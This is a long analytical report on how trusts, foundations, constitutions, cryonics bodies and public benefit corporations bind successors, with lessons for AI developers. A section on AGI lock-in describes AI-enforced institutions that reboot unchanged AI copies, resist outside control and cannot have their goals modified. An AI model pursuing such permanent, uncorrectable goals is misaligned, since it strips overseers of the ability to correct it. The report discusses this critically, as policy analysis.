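# Binding future decision makers for decades: lessons from trusts, foundations, constitutions and cryonics organisations for AI developers

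## The problem, and four kinds of institution that have faced it

A binding arrangement is a legal or organisational device meant to make later decision makers keep a commitment they might prefer to drop. Donors who endow hospitals use them, as do founders who leave a company to a foundation and politicians who draft constitutions. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have adopted them more recently, because some of their founders fear what less careful people might later do with the technology. In each case, successors will know things that nobody knows yet, and some of what they learn may be a good reason to break the commitment.

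DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, illustrates the problem. Demis Hassabis and his co-founders sold it to Google in 2014. According to *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025), Hassabis got Google to pledge that DeepMind's AI would never serve military or weapons purposes. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Alex Turner quotes Hassabis as having first wanted safety to be "trustless", meaning that it would not depend on anybody's good will. Hassabis later settled for having a say in decisions.

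In February 2025 Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing Google's new AI principles, which dropped its old prohibitions on weapons and surveillance. When Perrigo asked whether this was a compromise, Hassabis said no. He argued that the world had become more dangerous and democratic values were no longer certain to prevail, and that abstaining achieved less now that anyone could download capable AI models for free. Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reported that Google agreed in April 2026 to let the US Defense Department use its AI for classified work. Accounts of the terms conflict. Common Dreams, a news site, cites Reuters as reporting that the deal excludes developing lethal autonomous weapons, while Turner, a DeepMind research scientist who resigned over the deal, writes that it contains no binding safeguards. Four months after the deal, Hassabis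 handed over the daily running of DeepMind and became its chairman, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

Hassabis asked for the promise in 2014 and defended its removal eleven years later. Turner thinks a pledge ought to prevent this, since it is worth something only if it binds when keeping it requires a sacrifice. Hassabis thinks the facts changed. Both could be partly right, and someone drafting the clause in 2014 would have needed wording that let the promise be dropped for a good reason but not for a bad one. The clause would also have needed someone to enforce it, and the obvious candidates were the sellers, who now worked for Google.

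### Amendment, drift and capture

Entrenchment means making a rule harder to change than ordinary rules, or impossible to change. This is only one way to bind future decision makers. A founder can instead give control to someone who will refuse to change the rule. An entrenched rule binds nobody unless someone has both the right and the money to enforce it.

The dead hand is control by past people over present ones through terms that no longer serve their purpose or that the living reject. Age alone does not make a rule a dead hand, because many old rules still serve their purpose. Rejection by the living is harder to judge, because every binding arrangement is meant to outlast some rejection. If a board wants to escape an expensive promise this year, that is not enough to show that the promise is a dead hand. The case is much stronger if the people the promise protects also want it gone,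 and continue to want that over time.

Mission drift is the gradual movement of an institution away from its stated purpose without an open decision to change it. It is most easily confused with open amendment, in which people follow the procedure for changing the terms and leave a dated text that others can contest. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) similarly counts a change to a constitution as an amendment if its makers followed the existing procedure, and as a replacement if they did not. Across 92 features of the texts, amended constitutions correlated at 0.98 with their earlier versions, while replacements correlated at only 0.53 with their predecessors. Drift would not affect either figure, because it leaves the text unchanged. Reinterpretation by a court falls somewhere between drift and amendment, because the text stays the same but the judges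 publish their ruling and reasons.

By this test, Google amended its principles in 2025, even though Hassabis told Perrigo that nothing about them had changed. Denials like this do harm, because they make it harder for people to organise against an amendment.

Capture happens when a person or group, inside or outside an institution, gains control of it and uses it for their own ends. Drift can happen without anyone seeking control. Imagine a school founded for poor children that raises its fees slightly every year to cover its costs, until after forty years no poor family can afford it. This is drift, because nobody intended the result. It would be capture if a group of richer parents had won a majority on the board and raised the fees to reserve the places for their own children. Poor children are excluded in both cases, but the remedies differ. Regularly comparing the school's intake with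 its founding purpose might have stopped the drift, but it would have been useless against the parents because they would have controlled the comparison too.

A designer can lose a commitment that should have held or keep one that should have changed. Most devices that reduce one error increase the other. If a change needs the consent of 85% of a board, both good and bad changes will fail more often. The only way to reduce both errors is to find a person or procedure that can tell good reasons from bad ones, and then protect that person or procedure from corruption for decades. Turner sees the end of the DeepMind pledge as the loss of a commitment. On Hassabis's account, holding to it would have meant keeping an outdated rule.

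### Four kinds of institution

A trust is property held by trustees who must use it for named people or a stated purpose. The donor's terms bind the trustees and their successors. English common law long limited how far ahead a donor could tie up property for private beneficiaries, roughly to the lifetime of someone already living plus 21 years. Several US states have since abolished or greatly relaxed this limit. Charitable trusts may last forever. Named beneficiaries can take a trustee to court. In the United States, the state attorney general is mainly responsible for enforcing a charity's purposes on the public's behalf. A purpose trust has no named beneficiaries, so someone must be appointed to enforce it.

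Foundations can bind a business. The controlling owner of a foundation-owned company is a foundation, which has no owners of its own. The founder's charter therefore governs the foundation's board, and that board chooses or oversees the people who run the company. The arrangement has no end date. Outside investors may hold a minority of the shares and can complain about how managers treat them, but they usually have no say over the foundation's purpose. Complaints about the purpose go to a public supervisor, in countries that have one.

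Constitutions bind governments, including governments elected by people born long after the drafters died. Almost all drafters intend them to last indefinitely. Constitutions also have far more people and institutions who could complain of a breach than a trust or a foundation does, including opposition parties, courts and ordinary citizens. Even so, Elkins and colleagues trace most replacements to a head of government who found the limits inconvenient and either bypassed them or discarded the constitution.

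Cryonics organisations store people at very low temperatures after legal death, in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Members bind the organisation's future staff and directors for as long as that takes. Alcor, an Arizona organisation, calls this a "possibly centuries-long project" and pays for storage from a trust's investment income. Smithsonian Magazine's *200 Frozen Heads and Bodies Await Revival at This Arizona Cryonics Facility* gives an idea of the scale. Alcor's trust deed calls the people in storage "Patients" and, in the same sentence, "long-term research specimens".

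Cryonics belongs beside three much larger institutions because its beneficiaries cannot speak, vote or sue at any point while they are preserved. A living beneficiary of a trust can take legal action against a trustee who cheats them. Frozen members cannot, and they have no special legal standing. According to the legal information site FindLaw, the law treats a person as either alive or dead, with no suspended state in between. The dead do have some protection. The legal scholar Smolensky argues that they can hold legal rights, although they cannot make choices in real time. *Court Upholds Head-Freezing Contract*, from Iowa State University's Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation, describes a dispute in which a man's wish to have his head preserved prevailed because the law on anatomical gifts puts the donor's intent before the family's rights. But in that case an active organisation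 wanted to carry out the wish, and if the organisation loses interest, somebody else has to notice and object.

Some wealthy members also leave money in private trusts for their revived selves. Bloomberg's *Rich People Freeze Themselves, and Fortunes, for Future Revival* describes committees of "protectors", people with powers over such a trust, that take over when the first protector dies. An adviser working on these arrangements with Alcor told Bloomberg that over several centuries "you can't have anything static". Cryonics presents the founder's problem in its purest form, but the evidence from it is thin. The practice dates only from the 1960s, so no cryonics promise has lasted a century. The people in charge also tend to be members who expect to be stored themselves, so, unlike a company director, they have a personal reason to keep the organisation's promises.

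### The public benefit corporation

After the reshuffle at Google, its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left to start a public benefit corporation (PBC), the legal form that OpenAI and Anthropic also use. A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance investors' interests with a stated public benefit and the interests of the people the company affects. Delaware, the legal home of many large US companies, created its version in 2013. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires a PBC to name at least one specific public benefit in its charter and to report to its stockholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted that benefit. The company does not have to make the report public unless its charter or bylaws require it.

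Only stockholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue to enforce the balance. If the company is listed on a national exchange, $2 million worth of shares is enough when that is less than 2%. At a company worth $100 billion, plaintiffs would therefore need $2 billion worth of shares if it is unlisted, but only $2 million worth if it is listed. Like cryonics patients, people who have an interest in the public benefit but own no shares are poorly placed to complain. They cannot bring such a case, and under the Delaware Code directors owe them no duty on account of that interest.

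In July 2026, Delaware's Court of Chancery ruled for the first time on what these directors owe their stockholders. The case concerned MPower Financing, a lender to international students that was short of cash. It had accepted a rescue that could raise two existing investors' stake from about 25% to about 85%. Other stockholders sued, arguing that the committee approving the rescue had not searched hard enough for a better offer. Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) explains the reasoning. Directors who sell control of an ordinary Delaware company must seek the best price reasonably available, a duty known as *Revlon* after a 1986 case. The court held that this duty cannot coexist with an obligation to balance three interests, and it dismissed the suit. The statute protects any balancing decision that is informed and disinterested,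 unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it.

Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues conclude in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that boards acting in this way should have "significant protection and flexibility". That helps a board that wants to put its mission above a higher bid, but it would equally help a board that had lost interest in the mission, so long as the directors informed themselves and had no personal conflict of interest. Cooley notes that MPower won because the plaintiffs never alleged a failure to balance, rather than because the record showed that the committee had balanced anything. Leaving the form is not especially hard either, since Delaware dropped the requirement for a supermajority vote (a voting threshold above one half) in 2020. The PBC form therefore allows directors to keep a promise, but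 on its own it does rather little to make them keep it.

### How long a promise lasts

Suppose a commitment has the same chance h of being lost in each year that it is still in force. It survives t years with probability (1 − h)^t, so even a small yearly risk adds up to a large one over many years.

| Yearly chance of loss (h) | Survives 25 years | Survives 50 years | Survives 100 years | Even odds of loss by |
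|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 36% | 13% | 2% | year 17 |
| 2% | 60% | 36% | 13% | year 34 |
| 1% | 78% | 61% | 37% | year 69 |
| 0.5% | 88% | 78% | 61% | year 138 |

A founder who wants an institution to have a 90% chance of lasting a century needs its annual risk of loss, h, to be about 0.1%, or one loss per thousand years of operation. Nobody could confirm a figure that low by watching a single institution.

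Elkins and colleagues counted 792 constitutional systems since 1789 and estimated that half are gone by age 18 and that 19% remain at 50. The first figure corresponds to a constant h of about 3.8%, which would leave only 15% at 50, so the risk seems to fall somewhat with age. The pattern is less clear, because the 2007 draft shows peaks of risk around ages ten and thirty-five, while I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009), a blog post by one of the same researchers, gives a single peak of about 27 deaths per 1,000 at age fifteen, declining to 20 per 1,000 by fifty. A risk that never rose above 27 per 1,000 would leave at least 59% in force at nineteen, but Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton say in *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, the book on which the post draws, that only half last longer than that. These numbers probably don't support an estimate more precise than 2% to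 4% a year. The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014) reports that only 14 of some 900 national constitutions had reached a hundred, but many of the others were adopted too recently to have done so.

These death rates are for whole documents, but a document can survive after a promise in it has been removed. Elkins and colleagues recount that in the fifteen years before 2007, presidents in Brazil, Argentina and Colombia secured amendments that lifted their own term limits but left the constitutions in force.

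The assumption of a constant risk also leaves out the designer's uncertainty about h. If h is equally likely to be 0.5% or 2%, the chance of lasting a century is the average of 61% and 13%, which is 37%. Putting the average h of 1.25% into the formula gives only 28%. Differences in h between institutions also mean that a falling death rate among old ones does not prove that age strengthens them, since the fragile ones may have failed first.

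A related mistake is to split the promise into parts and multiply their separate chances of survival. Merkle points out in *Will Cryonics Work?* that a cryonics organisation can survive only if civilisation does, so treating the two as independent makes success look less likely than it is. The formula also leaves out the designer's second error, because it counts a harmful rule that nobody managed to repeal as a success.

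Risk is also concentrated in certain periods. Elkins and colleagues find that constitutions are most exposed during upheavals such as coups and defeat in war, when a government has the most to lose by keeping to the old limits. Google gave up little by keeping its promise to DeepMind while the laboratory was famous mainly for software that played the board game Go, so those years gave almost no evidence of what would happen once armed forces wanted the technology. A founder estimating h should try to picture the year in which the promise will be hardest to keep.

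## Deciding whether to bind successors at all

A founder who can picture when a promise will be hardest to keep still has to explain why the people then in charge, who never made it, should keep it. The best-known argument that nobody may bind successors is in Thomas Jefferson's letter to James Madison of 6 September 1789, written while France was drafting a constitution.

### Jefferson's nineteen years

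In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, Jefferson starts from a premise he calls self-evident, "that the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is the right to use property and take what it produces without owning it. Sloan (1993), in *The Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living*, calls the idea a cliché of the period, but Jefferson drew more radical conclusions from it.

Jefferson argues that when someone dies, their land goes back to society. An heir or creditor can receive it only because society's laws allow this, and an heir who pays the dead person's debts does so because those laws require it. When a whole generation has died, there is no law above both it and the next one. Jefferson concludes that generations relate to each other as independent nations do, and that one cannot leave debts to the next.

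Real generations overlap, so Jefferson needed a date on which one gives way to the next. He took a mortality table by the French naturalist Buffon, which gave the ages at 23,994 deaths, and imagined a society with a constant number of births each year and deaths at the ages in the table. Half of the people aged 21 or over at any time would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. Since the number of adults stays constant, new adults would then begin to outnumber the survivors who could have had a say in the original decision. Jefferson rounded the figure up to 19 years. He held that any debt, law or constitution lapses after that, and that the same principle applies to gifts of land to churches, hospitals and colleges.

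Jefferson's limit depends on how long people live. If every adult lived to 81 and ages were evenly spread, his method would give 30 years. For a population that never died, it would give no limit.

Successors can repeal rules they dislike, but repealing a rule is harder than letting it expire. Jefferson argued that repeal requires overcoming unequal representation, factions, bribery and procedural checks, while a law with an expiry date lapses on its own. He is right, and the point holds for boards as well as parliaments. Even if ending a rule and renewing it require the same majority, it matters which vote the board must hold, because a board that does nothing keeps the rule in the first case and loses it in the second.

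### Madison's reply

In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, his reply of February 1790, Madison argues that the living have a natural title to the earth only in its natural state. They also inherit the improvements made by the dead, and take on an obligation in return. A debt incurred to repel an invasion benefits people not yet born, and 19 years may be too short to pay it off. Madison's test is that the living should not owe more than they received. He thought few of the burdens nations inherit would pass it, which concedes a good deal to Jefferson.

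Madison is too quick to say that the living can settle this charge only by carrying out the wishes the dead attached to their improvements. People who inherit a good hospital could also settle it by leaving a good hospital to the next generation, even if it no longer treats the disease the donor had in mind.

Madison's practical objections are stronger. If a constitution lapsed on a fixed date, factions would form around each renewal and the country might be left with no government. If ordinary laws lapsed, most property rights would lapse with them, and property would lose value as the date approached. Jefferson had argued that obstacles to repeal protect bad laws, and Madison replies that the same obstacles would stop a legislature from re-enacting good laws in time. Expiry therefore raises the risk of losing good laws in order to lower the risk of keeping bad ones.

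Madison thinks people consent tacitly when they do not object. He argues that without tacit consent even majority rule would have no basis, because people who have just come of age have never agreed to be outvoted. He admits that the doctrine is dangerous in practice but hopes that well-designed government can contain the danger.

Tacit consent is a much better argument for binding successors in a trust or company than in a country. A trustee or director can read the terms before taking the job and can resign later, whereas most citizens are born under their constitution. So Jefferson's argument is weakest against private founders, at least for the people who run the institution, since outsiders who live with the results have not agreed to the terms.

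### Endowments that outlast their use

Anne-Robert-Jacques Turgot, who later ran the French royal finances, considered those outsiders in *Foundation*, a 1757 article for the *Encyclopédie*. He judged endowments by their results, so he did not need a theory of consent. *Turgot, the Fondations and the question of social needs* (2020) describes public utility as his sole criterion.

Turgot first argues that founders do not know enough. He cites asylums for "repentant women" that admitted only those who could prove a debauched life. The rule ensured that the money was spent as intended but did nothing about the causes of the problem. Next, he argues that zeal does not pass from one generation of staff to another. A first-time visitor to a hospital ward is horrified, while the attendants gossip over the groans of the sick. Because a foundation's income is guaranteed, nobody has to work to earn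 it. Founders appoint inspectors, but Turgot argues that the inspectors are lazy too and must themselves be inspected.

Turgot says that even a foundation that escaped all this would become useless, because needs change. Europe still had many leper hospitals long after leprosy had become rare. Such places survive because some people profit from them, while everyone else is slow to notice the problem and even slower to act on it.

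Turgot's evidence is uneven. He claimed that free food and lodging had made Spain and parts of Italy poorer, but he cited only "a thousand travelers" and never considered that poor places might attract more charity. The leper hospitals are a better example, since anyone could count the lepers. He proposed replacing endowments with voluntary subscriptions, because subscribers can stop paying as soon as somebody misuses the money. He also thought the state had every right to redirect or abolish old foundations. But a government with that power can also close useful foundations. *How Five Centuries of Educational Philanthropy Disappeared in the French Revolution* recounts how, a generation after Turgot wrote, France lost the endowments that had supported its schools.

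John Stuart Mill sought a middle position in *Corporation and Church Property* (1833), arguing that a founder's instructions should stand for the founder's lifetime and for as long afterwards as a prudent person could foresee, after which the state should be free to change them. In *Endowments* (1869), he also defended endowments as a way to pay for things that neither customers nor the majority wanted yet. This argument is a serious objection to Turgot's subscriptions, which depend on what people already sympathise with.

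In *The dead hand* (1880), Hobhouse argued against founders' lasting control over their gifts, in a country with many endowments. *Lands and Property in Mortmain*, a pamphlet that draws on his book, reports that one official inquiry found 29,000 endowed charities and missed many more. People objected that donors would give less if later generations could alter their gifts. According to The Spectator's review of the book that year, the answer was that the Reformation began with wholesale attacks on endowments and ended with many new ones. One episode in which so much else changed cannot prove that donors are indifferent to what happens to their gifts, but it does count against the claim that charity depends on perpetual obedience to the dead.

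Mill's limit is the most useful of these proposals for a designer, although the number of years must vary with what has to be foreseen. A medieval donor could not have foreseen the end of leprosy in Europe, but could easily have foreseen that trustees in any century would be tempted to pay themselves too much.

### Ulysses and his crew

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He blocks his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast, with orders to tie him tighter if he begs for release. Jon Elster made this story the standard illustration of precommitment. On his definition, which Verbeek (2007) sets out, people commit themselves when they act now in order to have fewer options later than they otherwise would. In *Ulysses Revisited*, Elster says they do this to protect themselves against passion, a change in their preferences,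 or time-inconsistency, in which the plan that looks best in advance no longer looks best when it is time to act. They can remove an option, attach a penalty to it, delay it, or avoid finding out about it.

Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, asks how the shipmates know whether to trust the Ulysses who told them to tie him to the mast or the one who later orders them to release him. They have good reason to trust the earlier one. He told them in advance what the later one would say, both want to get home, and the danger ends once the ship has passed the island. A founder and a successor forty years later are different people who may want different things, and a perpetual arrangement never releases the successor.

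Elster came to think he had taken the comparison too seriously. His later book, also called *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), examines the view that a constitution is a society binding itself. He credits the historian Jens Arup Seip with changing his mind by remarking that people in politics try to bind only others. DeepMind's pledge fits the remark, because the sellers wanted to restrict what the buyer could do. Google at least agreed to the pledge and received a laboratory in the same deal, whereas successors have no chance to agree to such an exchange.

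The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron further objects that a later majority wanting to repeal a rule has usually thought about the question and reached a different answer, rather than lost its reason as Ulysses did when he heard the Sirens. According to Estlund's summary, Waldron argues that reasonable disagreement about justice and rights runs so deep that there is no moral basis for letting judges restrain majorities. González-Ricoy (2013), in *A Twofold Account of the Democratic Status of Constitutional Rights*, reports that Waldron thinks this holds even if a majority originally voted for the restraint, because a people can vote for an undemocratic policy without making it democratic.

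But reasonable people disagree about majority rule too, so an argument that rules out every contested constraint may also rule out Waldron's own procedure. Eisgruber argues in *Democracy and Disagreement* that Waldron underestimates how institutionally complex constitutional self-government is. Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, offers the best defence of inherited rules, which is that a majority cannot decide anything until some rule has settled who votes and how to count the votes. Successors who inherit such rules have more power because they can start governing without first fighting over procedure.

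Holmes's defence works well for procedural rules, such as fixed terms for directors, but it gives little support to a rule that the company may never sell to an army. Waldron's objection is much weaker inside a company, because the majority he wants to protect consists of citizens with equal votes. A board of seven has no comparable claim to the final decision, and neither do stockholders whose votes depend on how many shares they own.

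### Reasons that survive the objections

The first good reason to bind successors is that people rely on the commitment. Jefferson imagined the French under Louis XV borrowing from Genoa and agreeing to pay nothing for 19 years, then 12⅝% a year for ever. After 19 years of compounding at 5%, a year's interest on the debt at 5% equals 12⅝% of the original loan, so the lenders would earn an ordinary return while the borrowers' successors paid all of it. Jefferson thought the successors owed nothing, and he wanted France to announce the 19-year limit in its constitution so that lenders would be on their guard. This is fair enough to lenders, who can charge more or refuse the loan. A warning is little use to people who cannot protect themselves later, such as a child, a hospital patient or a cryonics member in storage.

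Suppose one of Turgot's leper hospitals has three patients left and the town badly needs a fever ward. The patients gave up their homes to come, so the trustees must care for them for life. But the trustees could open the other wards to people with fever, even if the founder wanted the building to treat leprosy for ever. Reliance therefore supports a strict duty to particular people for as long as they depend on it. Donors also rely on their terms, but they chose to make the gift, and Mill's period of reasonable foresight seems enough for them.

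A temptation that the founder can foresee is another good reason to bind successors, and here the comparison with Ulysses still works. The founder should be able to write down the argument that successors will make and explain why it will be a bad one. This is easy with trustees who want to raise their own pay, but it was hard with the DeepMind pledge. In 2014 anyone could have predicted that armed forces would pay well for capable AI and that executives would then say democracies needed it, but not whether the executives would be right. Foreseeing the temptation was a good reason to move the decision from people who would profit from the contract to somebody with no stake in it. A flat ban also required judging that military use would be wrong even if the democracies were in danger.

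The strongest reason to bind successors is to prevent irreversible harm. If successors drop a good rule, later people can restore it and repair the damage, unless the damage is permanent. However, an arrangement to prevent irreversible harm can also cause it. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), suggest that advanced AI might let a country commit irrevocably to retaliate against an attack with weapons of mass destruction, even at great cost to itself. This could deter an attacker, but if deterrence failed or the system mistook a false alarm for an attack, the retaliation would kill enormous numbers of people and nobody could call it off. The risk of irreversible harm is therefore a good reason to forbid irreversible acts, but a poor reason to require them.

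### Ending on purpose

A founder can also avoid much of the problem by closing the institution. Julius Rosenwald, who made his fortune at the retailer Sears, Roebuck, attacked perpetual endowments in a 1929 *Atlantic Monthly* article, *Principles of Public Giving*. He expected later generations to have their own donors, who would better understand the needs of their time. He required his own fund to spend everything within 25 years of his death. He died in 1932 and the fund closed in 1948, nine years before the deadline.

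The Gates Foundation is the largest foundation to choose this course. In May 2025 Bill Gates announced that it would spend about $200 billion by the end of 2045 and then close. The founders had planned for it to outlive them by some decades.

A closing date makes Turgot's objections much less serious. Gates has to foresee the needs of the next twenty years, which is hard but not absurd, and some of the people who started the work may still be there to finish it. But the date is itself a promise that can be changed. Gates brought his forward, and a future board whose members enjoyed their work would have good reason to push it back.

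Planned closure suits institutions that give money away, because other donors can take over their causes. It does not suit a duty to care for people who will still need care after the closing date, and it is risky for a ban. If a ban on a dangerous act lapses in 2045, anyone who wants to commit the act can wait until then. A sunset clause, which ends a rule on a set date unless someone renews it, is safe for a ban only if the people who can renew the ban are likely to be willing and competent. This is Madison's objection to Jefferson again, and it seems right for bans.

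### If AI could keep the promise

So far, this report has assumed that binding arrangements decay, because every institution has had to rely on staff who get bored, change their minds and die. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), published by the research organisation Forethought, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could change this. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. With it, they claim, people could build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and possibly trillions. They say much less about whether anyone will do so.

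The argument starts from the gaps in a written charter, which later readers fill as they please. An AI system that had learned the founders' intentions in detail could answer questions the founders never considered, and digital storage would keep it intact. If each stored copy of a piece of data has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the majority of three copies will be wrong about 0.03% of the time, and the majority of five about 0.001% of the time. An accident that hit every copy at once would defeat this, so the proposal is to spread the copies across the Earth.

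To keep its staff motivated, the institution would replace humans with AI systems that shared its goal. Their values might shift as they learned about the world, so for any important decision the institution would restart an unchanged copy of the original system, brief it and ask for a ruling. It could brief several copies in different ways to see whether the answer depended on the briefing. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton. Lastly, the institution would need enough military and economic power to stop outsiders from overthrowing it. Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about memory and outside threats solid and the one about motivation less certain.

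MacAskill adds that a regime would not need all this technology at the start. If it could secure itself for 10 years, it might use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Ten such steps would last more than 10,000 years. But if each step had a 90% chance of success, the chance of all ten succeeding would be only 35%, so the argument works only if the risk falls quickly from one step to the next. MacAskill is not confident that lasting lock-in will happen, though he thinks events within our lifetimes are reasonably likely to have effects that persist.

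The economist Robin Hanson had already objected to a similar argument that MacAskill made in his 2022 book, *What We Owe the Future*. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson writes that immortality does not produce stable values. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change greatly, and software "rots" although it never ages. He also doubts that a single AI-backed power would get far enough ahead to impose its will on everyone else, and he fears that central powers strong enough to prevent lock-in might cause it.

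Restarting the original AI system answers part of this, since no ordinary firm can consult its founders as they were on the first day. But the restarted system has to judge a world it barely knows. Finnveden and colleagues accept that an institution sufficiently afraid of drift might have to stop philosophical inquiry, or even technological progress. Hanson's doubt that one power will pull ahead is harder to answer, because Finnveden and colleagues' argument about outside threats starts from an already dominant institution, which may never exist.

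Another problem is that nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably keep a goal. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which considers how the United States could make credible promises about its use of AI, points out that such a goal would have to survive many generations of AI systems, each helping to build the next. Locking in an AI system's behaviour would also prevent people from modifying its goals, and many researchers consider that ability necessary for preventing accidents. A founder who tried this too early might make an unintended goal permanent.

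If it did work, it would prevent the loss of zeal that Turgot complained of and remove the need for inspectors to oversee other inspectors. It would not correct the founder's ignorance. Jefferson's limit would not help either, because the authorities enforcing the rule would never die. MacAskill describes death as a natural brake on how long any set of values can last.

A rough calculation shows how much more harm an outdated rule could do if AI enforced it. Suppose a rule has a 1% chance each year of becoming harmful because circumstances change, and human institutions have a 2% chance each year of dropping it, whether it is good or bad. The rule will last 50 years on average, and will be useful for about 33 of them and harmful for 17. If AI instead enforces the rule without fail for 10,000 years, it will be useful for 100 years on average and harmful for 9,900. That is three times as many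 useful years and nearly 600 times as many harmful ones. The numbers are invented, and a ban on something that would always be catastrophic might never become harmful. But few rules are that safe, and founders are bad at judging which ones are.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest making an institution stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. A founder who relies on human trustees gets some protection against his own mistakes without having to plan for it, because trustees argue, resign and die. A founder who hands enforcement to AI has to build that protection in correctly from the start.

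## Writing the terms of a perpetual trust, and how courts rewrite them

A founder who relies on human trustees has to give them written terms. The founder, whom lawyers call the settlor, signs a deed or will that transfers property to the trustees and sets out what they must do with it. The trustees become its legal owners, so they can sell it, invest it and go to court over it, but they may use it only as the terms allow. If they break the terms, a court can remove them or make them repay the loss.

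The duty has little force unless someone can sue to enforce it, and for a charity that is mainly the attorney general. In *Edmund Jackson vs. Wendell Phillips & others* (1867), a case about money left to fight slavery, the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court heard the trustees and the heirs, then ordered the attorney general to join the case before it went further. The Uniform Trust Code, a model law that most US states have adopted in some form, also lets the settlor of a charitable trust sue, but this doesn't help once the settlor is dead. Members of the public can rarely sue. In Pennsylvania, according to Goldman's *Just What the Doctor Ordered*, only the trustees, the attorney general and people with a special interest in the trust may take part in a case about it. A non-charitable purpose trust, such as Anthropic's, may have to rely on whatever enforcer its deed appoints.

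The terms can take three forms. A purpose is an end the trust should serve, such as teaching people to appreciate art. A rule of conduct requires or forbids a particular act, such as moving a painting. A procedure sets out who decides and how. Most trust deeds contain all three, and many of the disputes below arose because the settlor never said which should take priority when they conflicted.

### How long a trust may last

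The rule against perpetuities is the common law's time limit on private trusts. In the lawyer John Chipman Gray's classic wording, an interest in property must vest, if it ever does, "not later than twenty-one years after some life in being". An interest vests when it is settled who owns it. Suppose a man leaves a fund to his daughter for life and then to those of her children who reach 21. All her children will be born by the time she dies, so the last of them will reach 21 within the period. If the age were 30, the gift to the children would fail, because a child born after the man's death might turn 30 more than 21 years after everyone alive at his death has died.

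Sitkoff and Schanzenbach (2005), in *Jurisdictional Competition for Trust Funds*, trace the period to the idea that settlors can judge the needs of people they know, and of those people's children until they grow up, but not the needs of anyone later. This turns Mill's period of reasonable foresight into a formula. Lawyers found ways to stretch the period. For example, a settlor could name a dozen healthy babies from long-lived families and end the trust 21 years after the last of them died, which would probably take about a century.

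Charitable trusts are exempt from this time limit on private trusts because the public's need for schools or hospitals has no natural end, and because courts can rewrite charitable terms that go out of date. The Massachusetts court noted that it had changed charitable schemes to an extent impossible in a private trust.

Tax was the main reason so many states later dropped the limit for private trusts. In 1986 Congress taxed transfers that skip a generation but exempted the first $1 million from each donor. If a donor put the exempt amount into a trust, it escaped further transfer taxes for as long as state law allowed the trust to last. By the end of 2004, twenty states had abolished the limit for trusts. Sitkoff and Schanzenbach compared states' trust business before and after abolition and found that abolition added about $6 billion to the average state's reported trust assets. Seventeen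 states had abolished the limit within the period they studied, which implies that about $100 billion moved, or roughly a tenth of all the trust assets reported to federal banking authorities in 2003. Only states that did not tax the income of trusts from out of state gained. One of the researchers later wrote on The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, that the estimate was dated, and too low because it covers only trustees that are federally regulated banks. The Nation's *How the Rich Can Keep Their Homes, Businesses, Artwork, and Wealth Tax-Free* counts 28 states that now allow trusts to last for ever or nearly so.

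*Perpetuities or Taxes* (2006), by the same two scholars, suggests that these sums owe more to tax than to a strong wish among rich people to govern their descendants. Before the 1986 tax, a state that abolished the rule attracted no extra trust business. Legislatures also abolished it with little or no debate about its merits. A settlor should not assume that the new law is permanent. The constitutions of nine states forbid "perpetuities", yet five of those states have passed laws that purport to allow trusts that are perpetual or effectively so.

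### Franklin's two hundred years

Benjamin Franklin, who died in 1790, left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia and set a term of 200 years. The cities were to lend the money at 5% to married tradesmen under 25 who had finished an apprenticeship. Franklin calculated that each £1,000 would grow to £131,000 in a century (£1,000 × 1.05¹⁰⁰ is about £131,500). Each city would then spend £100,000 on public works and lend out the other £31,000 for a second century. He expected that to grow to £4,061,000.

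Franklin forecast a total of about £8.1 million for Boston and Philadelphia, or $36 million at the exchange rate of his day. *Benjamin Franklin's legacy of virtue* (Yenawine, 1995) gives the actual total in 1991 as $6.5 million. Boston had about $4.5 million, a quarter of the $18 million forecast for each city, and Philadelphia had about $2 million, or a ninth.

A small difference in the yearly return would account for this large shortfall. If both funds had followed Franklin's plan and earned a steady 4.1% instead of 5%, they would have ended with about $6.5 million. Part of the trouble was that Franklin's rules depended on the fund always finding borrowers. He capped each loan at £60 and required two people to guarantee it. To lend out £131,000, a fund would have needed nearly 2,200 young, married borrowers who had trained as apprentices, all at once, in a century when factories were replacing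 apprenticeship. Too few people applied, some borrowers did not repay, and the managers had to put the idle money elsewhere. Yenawine adds that courts had to intervene to stop abuse of the trusts.

Franklin might have avoided some of this by telling the managers what the loans were for and letting them adjust the age limit and the cap. Even with those changes, 5% a year for two centuries was a lot to expect from small loans to young men. He handled the end of the term much better. He left the final sum to the cities and their states, "not presuming to carry my views farther", and no court had to declare that his plan had failed. Education Week (1990) reported that committees in both cities were working out how to spend the money in keeping with his wishes.

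### The grounds for a rewrite

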